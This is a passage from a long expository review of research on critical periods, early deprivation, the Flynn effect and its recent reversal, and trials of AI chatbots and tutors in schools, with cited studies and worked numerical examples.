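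The recovery was less complete than it sounds, because a cut-off at 80 misses differences above it. Someone with an IQ of 104 counts as unimpaired, even if it would have been 115 without the deprivation. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (Mackes, Golm and colleagues, 2020) reports brain scans of 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones as adults. The Romanian group's brains were 8.6% smaller, and their average IQ was about 11 points lower. Longer deprivation was associated with a smaller brain, even after the researchers adjusted for height and birth weight.

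We can't tell from the adoptees whether the first months of life are special, because nearly all of them entered an institution soon after birth. A child who left at thirty months had been there for about thirty months. To separate the effects of age and duration, researchers would need to compare children who spent the same length of time in institutions at different ages. The same problem affects the older research in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, which generally found lower IQs in children adopted later.

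Some evidence suggests that help after the early years still matters. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, found that adoptees who had received special educational support by age eleven tended to improve more in IQ between then and adulthood. However, the support was not randomly assigned, and children with low scores have more room to improve. Adoptees who had suffered the longest deprivation also improved more than the others, which fits a slow recovery but could partly be due to their low starting scores.

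### Learning a first language late

Language is probably the best human example of an ability that requires early experience. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom cannot sign, so some don't encounter a language they can fully perceive until they reach a school for the deaf. These children may have loving families and plenty to eat, so their language development is much better evidence about the role of early language experience than that of children raised in institutions.

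In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport reported tests of deaf adults who had all used American Sign Language for decades. Some had signed from birth, others had started between the ages of four and six, and others after twelve. The three groups were equally good at basic word order, but despite their long practice, the later people had started, the worse they handled the complicated forms of verbs.

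Rachel Mayberry, who studies language in deaf people, compared two groups who had learned to sign at about the same ages. People who had grown up hearing and speaking before they lost their hearing signed much better than late learners who had gone through early childhood without any full language. The age at which the late learners began to sign therefore doesn't fully explain their difficulty. Having an early language also seems to help people learn others later.

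The largest study of age and language concerns people who mostly had a first language already. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker analysed answers to an online English grammar quiz from about 670,000 people. The effect of age is hard to isolate because a person's current age is the age at which they began learning plus the years since, and people who began earlier have usually practised longer. The large sample allowed the researchers to model how fast people learn at each age, and in 2018 they estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about age 17.4 and then drops.

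Frans van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the data and disputed the sharp drop. When they treated different kinds of learner separately, they found a steadier decline among some of them. Many people also leave school at about seventeen and have less time for grammar. In both analyses, people who started later tended to do worse, but a gradual decline can be explained without a critical period that ends at seventeen. Neither analysis implies that starting early gives people better grammar than native speakers have.

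Children who grew up without human company are weak evidence about the timing of critical periods, though Dannefer and colleagues count them among the strongest evidence that people need a community to develop. Popular accounts of critical periods often rely on Genie, a girl whom the authorities in Los Angeles found in 1970, aged thirteen, after her father had kept her in near-total isolation. She learned many words but never acquired normal grammar. But she had suffered hunger and violence as well as a lack of conversation, and nobody knows how she would have developed in an ordinary family. In other cases, parents may have abandoned or hidden children because they were already disabled, and many of the older stories about feral children are unreliable. The studies of deaf people avoid most of these problems.

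### Why repairing deprivation is different from adding ability

Early deprivation can greatly lower ability, but giving a child more than the normal amount of experience need not raise it above the normal level. Similarly, sailors with scurvy recover quickly if they eat lemons, but a well-fed person who eats ten lemons a day doesn't become exceptionally healthy.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each daily hour of attention from an adult adds 10 points to a child's IQ up to four hours, and further hours add nothing. A child who goes from no attention to three hours gains 30 points, but one who goes from four hours to eight gains none. Researchers who studied only children getting zero to four hours would see a straight line, and might wrongly predict that eight hours would add 40 points more than four.

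The Romanian studies cover only the low end of this range. To study the high end, researchers would have to take healthy children from ordinary or fortunate homes, give half of them extra enrichment, and test their unaided abilities as adults. The best-known trials of early enrichment enrolled poor children instead, because their organisers wanted to help them.

The Carolina Abecedarian Project, which began in the 1970s, randomly assigned about 110 infants from poor families either to full-time educational day care until they started school or to a comparison group. Its results are among the more encouraging because, as Humphreys and colleagues note, the children who received the day care still had higher IQs at 21. But by then the difference was only about four points, much less than at age three, and both groups averaged below 100.

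The Perry Preschool Project in Michigan studied 123 poor children with low test scores. One group got up to two years of good preschool with weekly home visits, and the other got nothing extra. The preschool group's IQs rose sharply at first, but the advantage had disappeared by about the age of eight. Even so, more of them finished school, fewer got into trouble with the police, and at 54 they still did better on tests of planning and self-control. These results are a good argument for preschool, but they are evidence against the idea that early teaching permanently raises IQ.

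Baby's First Years tested the effect of money rather than teaching by giving 1,000 low-income American mothers either $333 or $20 a month, starting shortly after their babies were born. When the babies were one, recordings of their brain activity suggested a difference between the groups, which newspapers reported widely. At age four, the children whose mothers received the larger payments showed no clear benefit on the study's main measures of language and thinking. An early change in brain activity may not lead to a lasting change in what a child can do.

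Test gains often fade after such programmes end. One explanation, which Humphreys and colleagues mention, is that the enrichment stops because children go on to worse homes or schools than the programme provided. Another is that other children catch up once they start school. If the first explanation is right, a permanently rich environment might produce permanent gains, and an advocate of childhood computing could fairly reply that children keep their computers after the age of five. But the gains would then depend on the continuing environment rather than on an early critical period.

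This evidence doesn't rule out raising healthy children's intelligence above today's normal range. Today's normal childhood is not the best possible one, and average test scores rose during the twentieth century. But studies of orphanages can't show that technology in early childhood would produce large gains, so those who expect such gains need to supply other evidence.

### Reopening or lengthening the window

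If molecular brakes keep critical periods from reopening in the adult brain, releasing them might let adults learn like children again. The best-known attempt in humans used valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that also changes gene activity. In 2013, Judit Gervain, Takao Hensch and colleagues reported giving 24 young men with little or no musical training either valproate or a placebo for about two weeks, during which the men practised associating notes with names. The men then tried to identify 18 notes. Those on valproate averaged about five correct answers, compared with about three expected from guessing.

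This is a real difference, but far from perfect pitch. The groups later swapped treatments, and the advantage did not clearly reappear. The researchers suggested that what the men learned in the first round may have interfered with the second. With so few people, chance is also a reasonable explanation, and deciding between the two would take a much larger trial.

The work on psychedelics was done in mice. Young mice learn to prefer bedding on which they have spent time with companions, and adults largely stop learning this. In 2023 Romain Nardou, Gül Dölen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins reported that several drugs, including psilocybin, LSD and ketamine, restored this learning in adult mice. The effect of a single dose lasted from about two days with ketamine to about four weeks with ibogaine, which is impressive and may matter for psychiatry. The drugs reopened the critical period for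 one kind of social learning, but the study does not show that the mice became better at solving problems.

Reopening a critical period also brings back its risks. An adult rodent without its perineuronal nets can rewire its visual cortex, which could help an animal with a lazy eye. But if one of its eyes is then closed, the cortex comes to respond less to that eye, which would not happen in a normal adult. Memories may also become less secure. Dissolving the nets in an adult rodent's amygdala before it learned to fear a sound made the new memory easier to erase. This might help a patient with a phobia, but it would be less welcome to a surgeon who has spent years learning anatomy.

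*Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* says that the benefit of confining plasticity to a narrow window remains unclear. Stability is an obvious candidate, because the rest of the brain would have trouble interpreting signals from a visual system that kept rebuilding itself. A circuit that already works well also has more to lose from change than an unfinished one.

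In an essay for the website Edge, Gopnik argues for a longer childhood, rather than a drug, as a way to make people smarter. Species with long childhoods tend to depend more on learning and flexible behaviour, and humans have the longest childhood. She calls children the "R & D department" of the species, because adults keep them alive while they learn. School extends this period of supported learning, sometimes into the thirties. She thinks that longer immaturity has already made people much smarter, and that genetic and neurological techniques could prolong immaturity further.

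Comparing species provides weak support for this. A long childhood may help humans because their brains can use it, but more schooling would not give a chimpanzee human abilities. Gopnik also cites the rise in test scores as schooling spread. That may well show an effect of teaching, but teaching someone for longer is not the same as keeping their brain immature.

Gopnik herself worries about a trade-off between flexibility and effectiveness. Young brains are more flexible but less efficient, and children are good at learning but terrible at getting things done. She suspects that people cannot fully have both at once. Long schooling also requires somebody to support the learners, and she points out that it postpones the practice that teaches skills such as cooking and looking after children.

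In a race with machines, a longer childhood also slows the human cycle of improvement, a drawback she does not discuss. If people started building better technology at thirty-five instead of twenty-five, each cycle would take ten years longer, and they would have to contribute much more in each one to keep the same pace.

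## How family, schooling and social change affect measured intelligence

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. This rise is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn of the University of Otago in New Zealand, who documented it in many countries. In several rich countries, scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall.

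The rise was hard to explain, because studies of twins seemed to show that upbringing makes little difference to adult IQ.

### Heritability and the average

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins resemble each other much more closely, genes probably contribute to the variation. A rough method is to subtract the fraternal twins' correlation from the identical twins' and double the result. Correlations of 0.8 for identical twins and 0.5 for fraternal twins give a heritability of 60%. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Flynn and Dickens, 2001) uses 75% for adult IQ, the middle of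 a range endorsed by a committee of the American Psychological Association.

A heritability of 75% means that genetic differences account for three-quarters of the variation in intelligence within a population, not three-quarters of any one person's intelligence. It doesn't limit how far the average can move. Suppose every child in a country learns from the same textbook. The textbook contributes nothing to the differences between children, so heritability can be high. If the government replaces it with a much better one, every child may improve while heritability stays the same. Height is about 80% heritable in rich countries, yet the average height of European men rose by about 11 centimetres between the 1870s and the 1970s, as food improved and childhood disease declined.

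Even so, the size of the rise in IQ was a puzzle. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had worked out how much better one group's environment would have to be than another's to produce a large gap in IQ, and Dickens (2008), in *What is g?*, explains the calculation. If environment accounts for 25% of the variation in IQ, the correlation between the two is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. An environment one standard deviation better than average then raises IQ by only half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. For a generation to score 15 points higher than its parents' generation, its average environment would have to be two standard deviations better, which is better than about 98% of the environments its parents' generation had.

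Flynn found IQ gains of 9 to 20 points a generation. When he applied Jensen's method to these gains, he calculated that the average environment of the present generation would have to be in the top 0.1 per cent by the previous generation's standards, which is hard to believe of a whole country. Dickens and Flynn later solved this puzzle by dropping the method's assumption that genes and environment are independent of each other.

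### Adoption into better-off homes

Adoption gives a child a different home but leaves the child's genes alone. In 1989 the French psychologists Christiane Capron and Michel Duyme reported on adopted children whose biological parents were either very well off or very poor, and whose adoptive parents were too. All four combinations are rare, and they found only 38 such children. The children's average IQs at about fourteen were:

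| | Well-off adoptive home | Poor adoptive home |
|---|---|---|
| Well-off biological parents | 119.6 | 107.5 |
| Poor biological parents | 103.6 | 92.4 |

Adopted children scored about 12 IQ points higher if their adoptive parents were well-off, whether or not their biological parents were. They scored about 16 points higher if their biological parents were well-off, though this difference could reflect conditions during pregnancy as well as genes. Each group had ten children or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain.

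Kenneth Kendler and colleagues made a larger comparison in Sweden in 2015, using 436 sets of full brothers in which the biological parents raised at least one boy and adoptive parents, who were usually better educated, raised another. On the army's tests, which nearly all Swedish men took at eighteen to twenty, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 points higher on average. Among more than 2,000 sets of half-brothers, the difference was 3.2 points. The adopted brother's advantage grew with his adoptive parents' education, and in the few families where the biological parents were better educated, he tended to score lower than the brother who had stayed. This suggests that the difference came from the home rather than from adoption itself.

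Adoption can produce these gains even though, as Dickens notes, most studies detect no correlation between the IQs of adoptees and those of their adoptive families by late adolescence or adulthood. If adoption added exactly five points to every child's IQ, the average would rise by five, but the differences between the children would stay the same, and so would the correlation. Adoptive homes also tend to be similar to one another, in that most are fairly good, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

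Adoption can also help after the first few years. In 1999 Duyme and colleagues described 65 French children with a history of neglect or abuse, whose IQs averaged 77 shortly before they were adopted at four to six years old. As adolescents they averaged 91. The researchers had selected children with low scores, who tend to do somewhat better on a second test even without adoption, so adoption can't explain all the gain. But the children in the best-off homes gained about 19 points and those in the poorest about 8, a difference that is harder to explain by selection.

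### Extra years of school

People who spend longer in school have higher IQs, though this could simply be because cleverer children stay on. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined the studies that try to get round this problem in a meta-analysis of 2018, which covered 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people. On average, an extra year of education went with 3.4 more IQ points, but the estimate depended on the method:

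| How the studies made the comparison | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| People with equal scores earlier in life | 1.2 |
| People before and after a rise in the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the date that decides who starts school first | 5.2 |

The middle figure may be the most useful. It comes from laws that kept both stronger and weaker pupils in school, and researchers mostly tested these people as adults, so the benefit lasted. The largest figure comes from children who were usually tested while still at school, and nobody knows how much of their advantage remains once their peers have had as much schooling.

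Gains from ordinary schooling therefore seem to last better than gains from preschool programmes, perhaps because people with more education go on to jobs that keep their minds busy. Most of these studies concern a year or two of ordinary schooling, so a gain of 3.4 points per year does not reliably imply a gain of 34 points over ten extra years.

It is also unclear which abilities education improves. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary studied about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at eleven and several more at about seventy. The results best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, rather than a general ability underlying them. The same question arises about the Flynn effect, on a much larger scale.

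### Which abilities rose

Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek published the main meta-analysis of the Flynn effect in 2015, covering 271 samples from 31 countries and almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall IQ rose by 0.28 points a year. Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.41 points a year, spatial ability by 0.30, and crystallised ability, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, by 0.21. Adults gained more than children, which counts against the idea that changes in early childhood caused most of the rise. The gains slowed in the later decades.

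Flynn and Dickens describe a similar split in countries such as Britain and the United States after 1950. Scores hardly rose on tests close to schoolwork, such as reading and arithmetic, but rose greatly on tests that ask people to complete a pattern or find what two things have in common. Flynn liked to use the example of asking what a dog and a rabbit have in common. A modern child gets full marks for answering that both are mammals. A country child in 1900 might have answered that you use a dog to hunt a rabbit, which would earn a low mark even though it is true and useful.

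The rise in IQ scores over the past century must consist partly of gains in something narrower than general intelligence, such as the habit of sorting the world into abstract categories. If IQ points had the same meaning in every generation, the average person a century ago would have an IQ of about 72 by today's standards, close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. Flynn thought this absurd. The average person of the time held down a job, ran a household and followed the rules of baseball or cricket.

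Researchers dispute whether *g*, the statistical factor that psychologists use to represent general intelligence, rose at all. If it had, scores should have risen most on the tests most closely related to it. In an earlier paper also called *What is g?*, Dickens (2007) finds mixed results. Two studies reported a strong correlation between how closely a test is related to *g* and how much its scores rose, most others reported a weak one, and the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton found a negative one in several countries. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues also rejected the idea that a rise in *g* alone explains the gains. Rushton and Jensen concluded that the gains do not show that cognitive ability is malleable.

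Dickens thinks they misunderstand *g*. He compares it to skill at basketball. Tall people and people with good coordination play more, so they practise shooting, dribbling and everything else, and the skills come to correlate even if no single physical trait lies behind them. If the league doubled the length of games and barred players from returning once they left the court, players would train for endurance, and it would improve far more than their shooting. The gains would not match the usual pattern of correlations, but the players would still be better at basketball, especially under the new rules.

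This is a good reply to the claim that uneven gains can't be real, but it does not show that IQ gains made people much better at difficult intellectual work, such as designing computers. A society may get better at abstract reasoning because its schools and offices require it, while its best engineers improve much less than the average person.

### A feedback model of the rise

In *Psychological Review*, Dickens and Flynn (2001) proposed that people's abilities affect their environments as well as the other way round. A child who finds school slightly easier than her classmates may study more, earn praise, spend time in the library and move into a higher class. All of this improves her ability further. Dickens writes the process as two equations:

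M = aG + bE

E(t) = cM(t−1) + e(t)

Here M is measured ability, G is genetic endowment and E is the quality of the environment. The numbers a and b are the strengths of genes and environment. A person's environment at time t depends on their ability in the previous period, with strength c, and on outside influences e, such as a new school. If the outside influences hold steady, ability eventually stops changing, and putting the second equation into the first gives its final level:

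M = (aG + be) / (1 − bc)

Each extra point of ability adds bc further points through its effect on the environment. This feedback therefore multiplies the effects of genes and lasting outside influences by 1/(1 − bc).

The model also has a "social multiplier", because other people are an important part of anyone's environment. Flynn and Dickens give the example of a few basketball players who learn to shoot with either hand. Others imitate them, the standard rises, and anyone who wants to stand out has to learn something more. A simple way to include this is to add a term dP to the second equation, where P is the average ability of the people around someone. For a whole population, M and P rise together, so the feedback increases from bc to b(c + d).

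Suppose b is 1, c is 0.5 and d is 0.3, and a change in society, such as more demanding jobs, adds 3 points directly. These values are invented. In this table, a round is the time it takes for a change in ability to affect the environment:

| Round | Gain if one person gets the push | Gain if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 13.4 |
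| In the end | 6 | 15 |

Feedback doubles the original 3-point gain when only one person receives it, but multiplies it by five, to a full standard deviation, when a whole population does. The outside change therefore no longer has to be enormous, which removes Jensen's difficulty. Flynn and Dickens calculate that plausible changes could produce a gain of 20 points in one generation. This shows that such feedback could explain the rise, but researchers would have to measure the strength of each effect separately to show that it did.

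Twin studies would miss most of this feedback. Identical twins who grow up apart start with similar abilities, so they tend to find similar books, friends and lessons, whose effects are then counted as genetic. Beam and Turkheimer (2013), in *Phenotype–environment correlations in longitudinal twin models*, showed this by simulating 1,000 pairs of identical twins and 1,000 pairs of fraternal twins. They gave genes a constant effect, but let each twin's environment depend partly on that twin's previous score. Fraternal twins became less alike as small genetic differences led them into different environments, while identical twins did not. As a result, estimated heritability rose from 0.32 to 0.47 over five tests under the standard method. Sauce and Matzel likewise argue that hidden links between genes and environment inflate estimates of genetic effects.

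### Why the gains fade or level off

The model also explains why the gains from preschool programmes fade. If one person in the example loses the 3-point push after the fifth round, the remaining gain halves each round, from 5.8 points to 2.9, then about 1.5, then 0.7. A child who leaves an enriched preschool for an ordinary school loses a similar push.

Dickens and Flynn argued in the American Psychological Association's *New Model of IQ Development* (2001) that raising children's IQs is not the way to raise adult IQs, because adult IQ depends mainly on the adult environment. They thought a childhood programme could have lasting effects if it taught children to seek out demanding experiences and made them want to keep doing so. On this model, growing up with computers would make people permanently cleverer only if they kept using them for demanding tasks.

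Dickens and Flynn's model is the strongest formal support for a feedback loop that makes people more intelligent, similar to the one in Good's argument about machines. But the gains in the model level off because each round of feedback adds less than the one before. In the example, a gain of 10 points produces a further 8, which produce another 6.4, and so on.

If the feedback, b(c + d), reached 1, every round would add another 3 points for as long as the push lasted. With feedback of 1.1, the gain would be about 48 points after ten rounds and 172 after twenty, which would be an intelligence explosion in people. Dickens rules this out in his 2007 paper by assuming that the equations have a finite solution.

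The evidence suggests that he was right to do so. If a person's own feedback, bc, were 1 or more, preschool gains would last or grow after the programme ended, but they usually fade. Social feedback could still take the total past 1, but then average scores should have risen faster and faster, and Pietschnig and Voracek found that the rise slowed. Weaker feedback can easily produce a steady rise. If the total is 0.8, as in the example, an outside push that strengthens by just 0.06 points a year will eventually raise scores by 0.3 points a year, roughly the historical rate.

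The internet could plausibly strengthen the social part, because it lets people learn from far more capable people than they would ever meet. If d rose from 0.3 to 0.4 in the example, the population's multiplier would double from 5 to 10. But large effects of this kind should have shown up in test scores by now. The multiplier can also amplify declines, since, as Dickens writes in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, the original push decides which way scores go. An outside change that lowered everyone's score by 1 point could end up lowering it by 5.

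In *Expanding variance and the case of historical changes in IQ means*, Rowe and Rodgers (2002) also objected that the feedback should have widened the gap between high and low scorers as the average rose. This would follow if people's environments had come to match their abilities more closely. But an equal push for everyone, as in the example, raises the average without changing the spread.

A rival explanation is heterosis, the benefit offspring can get when their parents come from previously separate populations. Its main advocate, Michael Mingroni, points out that height, head size and short-sightedness increased along with IQ, which suggests a common cause. Dickens considers this the best argument his critics have made. He replies that Americans stopped getting taller in about 1952 while their IQs kept rising, and that in Norway height rose mostly among the tall, while IQ rose mostly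 among low scorers.

### Where scores have fallen

Norway has the best evidence of a reversal in IQ scores, because its army tested most young men at eighteen or nineteen. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, report that average scores rose for decades but began to fall with men born after 1975. Conscripts' scores also fell in Denmark and Finland.

Possible explanations for the decline included immigration and parents with lower IQs having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested such explanations by comparing brothers with the same mother and father. If only the mix of families had changed, there would be no trend between brothers. Their paper *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) covers men born from 1962 to 1991. They found the rise, the turning point and the fall within families as well, so a changing mix of families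 can't explain the decline. Heterosis can't explain the earlier rise either, at least in Norway, because brothers have the same parents and so the same mixture of ancestry. Bratsberg and Rogeberg acknowledge that their analysis does not identify what in the environment changed.

The American results are more mixed. In 2023 Elizabeth Dworak, William Revelle and David Condon analysed the answers of nearly 400,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell in verbal reasoning, completing patterns and continuing series of letters and numbers, but rose in mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. The study is weaker evidence than an army's test of nearly every young man, because its participants were volunteers and the kind of person who takes a free online personality and ability test may have changed over the twelve years.

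International surveys test skills that people learn, such as reading, rather than IQ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies for its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. Compared with about a decade earlier, literacy clearly improved only in Finland and Denmark, and stayed about the same or fell elsewhere. Numeracy improved in eight countries. Both rounds sampled all residents in this age range, so ageing and immigration could account for some of the changes. Finland and Denmark are also among the countries where conscripts' IQ scores had fallen earlier. The results cover different people and dates, but they are a reason not to treat every test as a measure of one national intelligence.

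The latest results for teenagers are worse. PISA, the OECD's test of reading, mathematics and science for 15-year-olds, covered 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in 2025. According to the OECD (2026), average scores in reading and mathematics across its members were the lowest on record. Reading had fallen by 28 points since 2015, which the OECD equates to about a year and a half of learning. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics fell by 22 points and science by 7.

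PISA's designers originally set its standard deviation at 100 points, so a 28-point fall is equivalent, relative to the spread of scores, to a fall of about 4 IQ points. That is slightly more than the Flynn effect used to add in a decade. The comparison applies only to size, because reading and IQ differ, and reading scores were among those that rose least in the twentieth century.

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading scores fell by 20 points among students from advantaged homes between 2022 and 2025, but by only 4 among disadvantaged students. A lack of books, computers or internet access at home is unlikely to explain this. In countries and economies outside the OECD, reading fell by 16 points over the decade and mathematics by 8. However, The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* lists several places where science scores improved over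 the longer term, including Lithuania, Turkey and Thailand.

### What could have caused the falls

*The Memory Paradox* (2025) partly blames schools for the fall in scores. It argues that Western schools began to put less weight on memorising facts and more on "learning to learn" in the 1980s, when the generation born after about 1975 was at school. Pupils may have had less practice in mental arithmetic, vocabulary and general knowledge. The timing fits Norway well, and the Norwegian army's test includes arithmetic and questions about words. But much else changed in the 1980s and 1990s. A stronger test would compare regions or schools that changed their teaching at different times, to see whether scores fell later where the change came later.

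The same paper also describes the correlation between growing dependence on digital devices and stagnating IQ scores as striking, though it acknowledges that correlation does not prove causation. The timing fits poorly in Norway. A man born in 1976 took the army's test in about 1995, before most homes had internet access, so the web cannot have started the decline. The Norwegian data also provide little evidence about smartphones, because the testing ran from 1970 to 2009 (Conversable Economist, 2019) and the iPhone appeared only in 2007.

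The spread of smartphones fits the timing of the PISA results better. Reading scores peaked in about 2012, when many teenagers were getting their first smartphones, and mathematics scores fell especially sharply after 2018. School closures during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021 very likely lowered scores further. However, NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* reports the OECD's view that the decline had started earlier in many countries and that no single factor explains it.

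AI chatbots cannot have started the decline, because ChatGPT was released in November 2022, after that year's PISA tests. By 2025, 46% of students in OECD member countries used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Chatbots could therefore have contributed to the 14-point fall in reading scores since 2022.

Surveyed students who used devices heavily or mainly for leisure tended to do worse, but the cause is unclear because students who struggle with reading may prefer videos to books. The next step is to randomly assign devices or limits on their use, as researchers have done in experiments on phones and AI tutors.

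Some of the fall may also reflect less effort. The OECD found that "hasty reading", meaning quick but inaccurate reading, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025 to 9% of cases. NDTV reports a larger rise, from 6.6% to 11.4% of students across 35 OECD countries. Hasty readers may have lost some ability to concentrate on a long text, or they may care less about a test that doesn't affect their grades. If they care less, their scores would understate what they can do when it matters. Less effort could also explain part of the decline in volunteers' or conscripts' scores, though nobody knows how much.

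These declines are evidence against the claim that information technology raises people's unaided intelligence, and does so faster each decade. These countries had more computers, phones and internet access in 2025 than in 2015, but their teenagers read worse. Any benefit from the technology was too small to offset whatever lowered scores. The recent fall was largest among students from advantaged homes, who are the least likely to lack good devices.

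The technology may not have caused the fall in scores. There are no similar countries without internet access to compare, so we can't rule out that scores would have fallen further without online lessons and dictionaries. The tests also exclude the help people normally have. A fifteen-year-old who reads less well than her mother did at that age, but can ask a search engine or a chatbot about any difficult passage, may still understand more of what she reads at home.

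## What digital technology does to people's unaided abilities

Unlike national test scores, experiments can isolate the effect of a technology. Researchers give a tool to some people at random, take it away, and then test everyone without it. They have run many such experiments with AI chatbots since 2023, and the results range from large gains to clear losses.

### Training, substitution and release

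A tool can change people's unaided abilities through training, substitution or release. In training, the tool makes people practise a skill, as a flight simulator does by requiring the pilot to land the plane. In substitution, the tool does the work and the person gets no practice. A driver who always follows satellite navigation may never learn the way to a town she visits every month. In release, people use the time a tool saves to do something harder, as when an engineer who no longer does long division by hand compares designs instead.

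Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a chatbot. Offloading always replaces some of a person's own mental work. Whether it makes people less able overall depends on how much they would have learned from that work and on what they do instead. If an engineer offloads her long division and spends the free afternoon watching videos, her long division gets worse and none of her other skills improve.

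Pocket calculators once raised a similar worry. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in school mathematics and found that using them in lessons did not hinder pupils' skills, even when the pupils were tested without calculators. But these pupils still had teachers who made them learn arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about children who have a calculator and no such teacher.

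Högberg would question the emphasis on unaided ability. He argues that technology is part of human thinking and always has been, using the example of a blind man's stick, whose tip becomes part of how the man perceives the street. The stick does make the man more capable, but anyone comparing people with machines has to consider which abilities people keep without the technology, because those are the abilities they can use to notice that a machine is wrong.

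### Reading as a precedent

Writing is the best historical example of a tool that trained its users' brains. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. In the readers, an area low in the left hemisphere responded strongly to written words, and part of the cortex that processes speech responded more strongly to spoken sentences. Most of these changes also appeared in people who had learned as adults, so they don't depend on a critical period in childhood. One small drawback was that the area for written words responded slightly less to faces.

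Learning to read also gives people a skill they can use without a book. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to remove the first sound from a spoken word or add one. Adults who had never learned to read mostly failed, while similar adults who had learned late in life mostly succeeded.

The readers' brains changed because they practised reading, usually for years. A phone that reads a page aloud gives its owner the same information without the practice, so there is no reason to expect the same change in the owner's brain.

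### Search engines and video games

Before chatbots, the main worry was that search engines would weaken memory. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. People who believed the computer would erase what they typed remembered more of it than people who believed it would be saved. This became known as the "Google effect". *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?* (Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues, 2025) still cites it as a reason to expect that AI will erode human abilities.

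Attempts to replicate the paper's results have had mixed success. In 2018 a large project to repeat well-known social science experiments failed to reproduce its finding that difficult questions make people think of computers. In 2021 other researchers reproduced the difference in recall between saved and erased information, but only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save it. People seem to have been deciding sensibly what to memorise, which doesn't show that their capacity to remember had shrunk.

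Video games may provide some mental training. In 2022 Bruno Sauce, Torkel Klingberg and colleagues reported on more than 5,000 American children who had taken tests at nine or ten and again two years later. Children who played video games more than average gained about 2.5 IQ points more than the average child. Time on social media made no clear difference. Watching videos seemed to help too, but that result disappeared when the researchers adjusted for parents' education instead of a broader measure of social background.

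The researchers also adjusted for genetic variants associated with educational success, which few studies of screen use do. But these variants capture only part of the genetic differences between children. The researchers did not assign the children to play, and a child whose reasoning is about to improve quickly may enjoy difficult games more.

### Trials of AI tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI in schools, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

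Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to guide pupils with hints that drew on their teachers' advice. The rest had only textbooks and other traditional materials. All of them then took a test without AI. Compared with the pupils who had no AI, the two groups did as follows:

| | Practice problems, with AI | Test, without AI |
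|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot got more problems right during practice than pupils who practised alone, but learned less. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm, but according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, its users did no better on the test than pupils who had practised alone, even though they had done more than twice as well in practice. A school that judged the tutor by its pupils' homework would therefore have greatly overestimated how much it helped them learn.

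An AI tutor did produce gains at Harvard. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes preliminary results from a study by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues of 194 students on a physics course in autumn 2023. One week, half of the students had a lesson in class while the others studied at home with a tutor that the researchers had built on GPT. The next week, the groups swapped. Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class, up from about 2.8 beforehand, so they learned roughly twice as much with the tutor.

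The comparison is demanding because students in the class worked through problems together and got feedback from experienced teachers. The tutor used the same problems and the teachers' own notes, and was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, KQED reports. Its main advantages were probably that students could go at their own speed and ask questions at any point. Still, the experiment covered two lessons at a very selective university, and the tests came straight after them.

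In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a longer programme for the World Bank at nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils aged about fifteen stayed after school twice a week for six weeks to study English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs, starting from prompts that told the chatbot to act as a tutor, while teachers walked around and kept them on task. The researchers chose participants by lottery from the pupils who wanted to join, and the rest continued with their normal lessons.

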